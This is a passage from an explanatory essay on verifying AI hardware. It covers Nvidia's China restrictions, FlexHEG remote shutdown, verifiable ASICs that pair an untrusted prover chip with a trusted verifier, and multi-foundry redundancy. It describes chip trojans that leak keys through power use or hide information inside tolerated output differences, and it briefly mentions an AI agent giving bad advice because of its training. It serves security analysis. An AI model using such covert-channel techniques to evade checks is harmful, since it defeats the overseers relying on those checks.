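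By November 2026, Nvidia had said in official filings that US restrictions had effectively shut it out of China's data-centre market, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents that found over $3 billion in computing projects tied to restricted Nvidia processors. That total includes plans as well as finished installations. Many of these processors would have to come through intermediaries, so their buyers face the custody problem as well as any doubts about the designer.

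The H20 dispute is also a warning for FlexHEG, because some versions would let an outside authority restrict a device or shut it down, much the same power that the Chinese regulator feared. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the hardware together and justify every choice to one another. This might have reassured both sides in the dispute, but they would have had to start designing together years before the H20 went on sale.

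### A slow chip that checks a fast one

The company can check what a chip produces instead of establishing what the chip is. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) pair a fast chip from an untrusted foundry with a slow chip from a trusted one. (An ASIC is a chip made for one task.) The fast chip, called the prover, carries out the computation and produces a proof that the result is correct. The slow chip, called the verifier, checks the proof with much less work than the computation would take.

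Their method treats the computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The prover first states the output. The verifier then asks random questions that turn the claim about the output into a claim about the layer before it. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input, which the verifier knows and can check directly. A prover that has given a false output must keep giving false answers that fit together, without knowing the next question. The chance that it succeeds is less than

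(log |y| + 5 × d × log G) / |F|

where |y| is the number of outputs, d the number of layers, G the number of operations in each layer and |F| the number of values the arithmetic allows. Logarithms are to base 2, with log |y| rounded up. With 20 layers, 16,384 operations and outputs per layer, and about 2^63 possible values, the chance is about one in 6.5 quadrillion. This holds no matter what someone has done to the prover's circuit, so dopant trojans, A2 and lookalike cells are all covered if they change the result.

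The proof doesn't depend on where the prover is, so a company that wants only correct results no longer needs to know which chip produced them. Relaying the question to another machine would do no harm, because a wrong answer would still fail the check.

The method's overhead severely limits its use. Wahby and colleagues combined chip designs, simulation and a cost model to compare the pair with a trusted chip that does all the work itself. The pair was more efficient only if the untrusted manufacturing process was more than a decade newer and the computation involved tens of thousands of suitable operations. For large examples of one mathematical transform, it was two to three times as efficient as the trusted chip, but it still used orders of magnitude more resources than running the untrusted chip without proofs. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) add in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*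 that these calculations left out the work of preparing data for the verifier in advance. The system also handles comparisons and single-bit operations inefficiently, which makes it a poor match for most AI software.

The verifier must also be trustworthy, so its chip still has to be inspected, though it can be a simpler and older kind. The proof also shows only that the prover performed the agreed computation, so it will still verify if an AI agent gives bad advice because of its training.

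A proof also doesn't show whether a chip leaks secrets. Becker and colleagues' trojan S-box gives correct outputs while exposing the key through its power use, so it would pass every check. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that the prover can communicate only with the verifier, and note that this may require separate power supplies and shielding. In their plan, the prover stays on the trusted side after delivery. If the counterpart holds it instead, the company can still check the answers but can't enforce the isolation.

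### Chips from several makers

A simpler way to check results is to run the same computation on chips from different foundries and compare the outputs. Wahby and colleagues point out that this fails if the foundries collude, which they consider a real possibility because so few can make advanced chips. The chips also need separate designs, or a backdoor in a shared layout will make them all give the same wrong answer.

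Aarne and Petrie apply the idea to two rival blocs. Each bloc builds its own guarantee processor, and the device stops if their outputs differ. Both blocs still have to trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. One bloc's enclosure could go inside the other's. With three processors, a majority can outvote one that is faulty or rigged.

Suppose each maker has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, and that compromised chips cooperate:

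| Arrangement | Chance that a wrong answer can pass | Chance that at least one chip can leak secrets |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 5% | 5% |
| Two chips that must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three chips with majority vote | 0.7% | 14.3% |

Using chips from more makers protects against wrong answers but gives more parties access to the secrets. With two chips, a single compromised maker can also stop the system at any time by causing a disagreement.

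Duplication is affordable for a small guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie give the example of its cost rising from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's. To duplicate the hardware that runs the agent itself, the company would have to pay for a second set of 1,000 accelerators. Accelerators of different makes also round numbers differently, so even two sets without trojans might not produce identical text. The comparison would then have to tolerate small differences, and a trojan could use that tolerance to hide information in an answer that still passes.
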